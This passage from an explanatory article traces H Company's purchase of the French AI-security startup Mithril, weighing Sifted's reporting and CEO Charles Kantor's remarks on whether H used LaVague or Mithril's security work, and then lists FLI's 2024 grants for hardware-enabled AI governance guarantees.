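Mithril's advice to BlindAI users suggests that the sale closed after late August, although the buyer could have kept publishing under Mithril's name. Mithril may already have been negotiating when Millet published the roadmap, but there is no source for this.

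H didn't announce the purchase, so it became public only when Sifted reported it on 1 May 2025. Some accounts therefore seem to date the sale to 2025. French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025), for instance, covered it as current news. It also gave Mithril's founding year as 2022 instead of 2021.

According to the same summary, H released its first agent, Runner H, after the purchase. Runner H came out in November 2024, but Sifted's dates don't establish whether the purchase closed before or after that.

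A month later, H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, said in Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) that H had bought Mithril essentially for security and for talent in that field. Kantor added that the product "was not our angle" and that "today that technology is not used in our products".

The unused technology Kantor referred to was LaVague, not Mithril's security technology. Sifted clarified the remark by inserting "web automation" before "product". Kantor didn't say whether H was using anything from BlindLlama, AIGovTool or AICert.

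One of Sifted's earlier sources had given a different impression of what H gained, saying that H put more effort into automated web testing after the purchase and was preparing an agent called Tester H for this work. Kantor released the agent in June 2025. It lets engineers create web tests from plain-language instructions, which is very close to what LaVague was for.

Both accounts could be true. H may have hired people who understood web testing and had them write new software, or it may have developed Tester H without them. Kantor had a commercial reason to present H's agents as its own work, and Sifted's source was anonymous and described only a shift in focus. Neither account shows that H copied LaVague's code.

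The security explanation is also plausible. Runner H connects to a company's files and messages in services such as Google Drive, Notion and Slack, so customers would want to know who else can see them, a question Mithril's staff had worked on for three years. But the interview doesn't describe any enclave or attestation in H's products, so it is unclear whether H wanted Mithril's methods or just engineers with security experience.

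### The team and FLI after the sale

Huynh joined H with part of the Mithril team but had left by May 2025, according to one of Sifted's sources. Sifted doesn't report what happened to Millet and Bessaa, or how many others moved to H.

The FLI prototypes remained open source, but by spring 2025 only two GitHub users had made their own copies of AICert. Neither project had an obvious group of outside developers ready to take it over.

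FLI and Mithril don't appear to have published another joint project after AICert. In 2023, FLI planned to release more demonstrations "in the coming months", but only AICert followed, almost eight months later. In autumn 2026, FLI's page on AIGovTool still linked to only one other post with Mithril, the article on AICert.

FLI continued to fund governance hardware. In the second half of 2024, it contributed $1 million to a $4.1 million funding round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are mechanisms for checking and enforcing agreements about how people develop and use AI, while keeping participants' data private. Jaan Tallinn, a member of FLI's board, separately gave $2.7 million, and Blake Borgeson gave $0.4 million.

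Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists most of the recommended grants, and Mithril isn't among them. The list may be incomplete, but FLI's grants on it already add up to exactly $1 million, which leaves nothing for Mithril from FLI's share:

- University of Southern California: $493,000
- Oregon State University: $254,000
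- Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst: $209,000
- Mila, a research institute in Quebec: $23,000
- Center for AI Safety: $21,000

All of these are universities or non-profit organizations. The companies on the list, such as Amodo Design and TamperSec, received their money from Tallinn and Borgeson.
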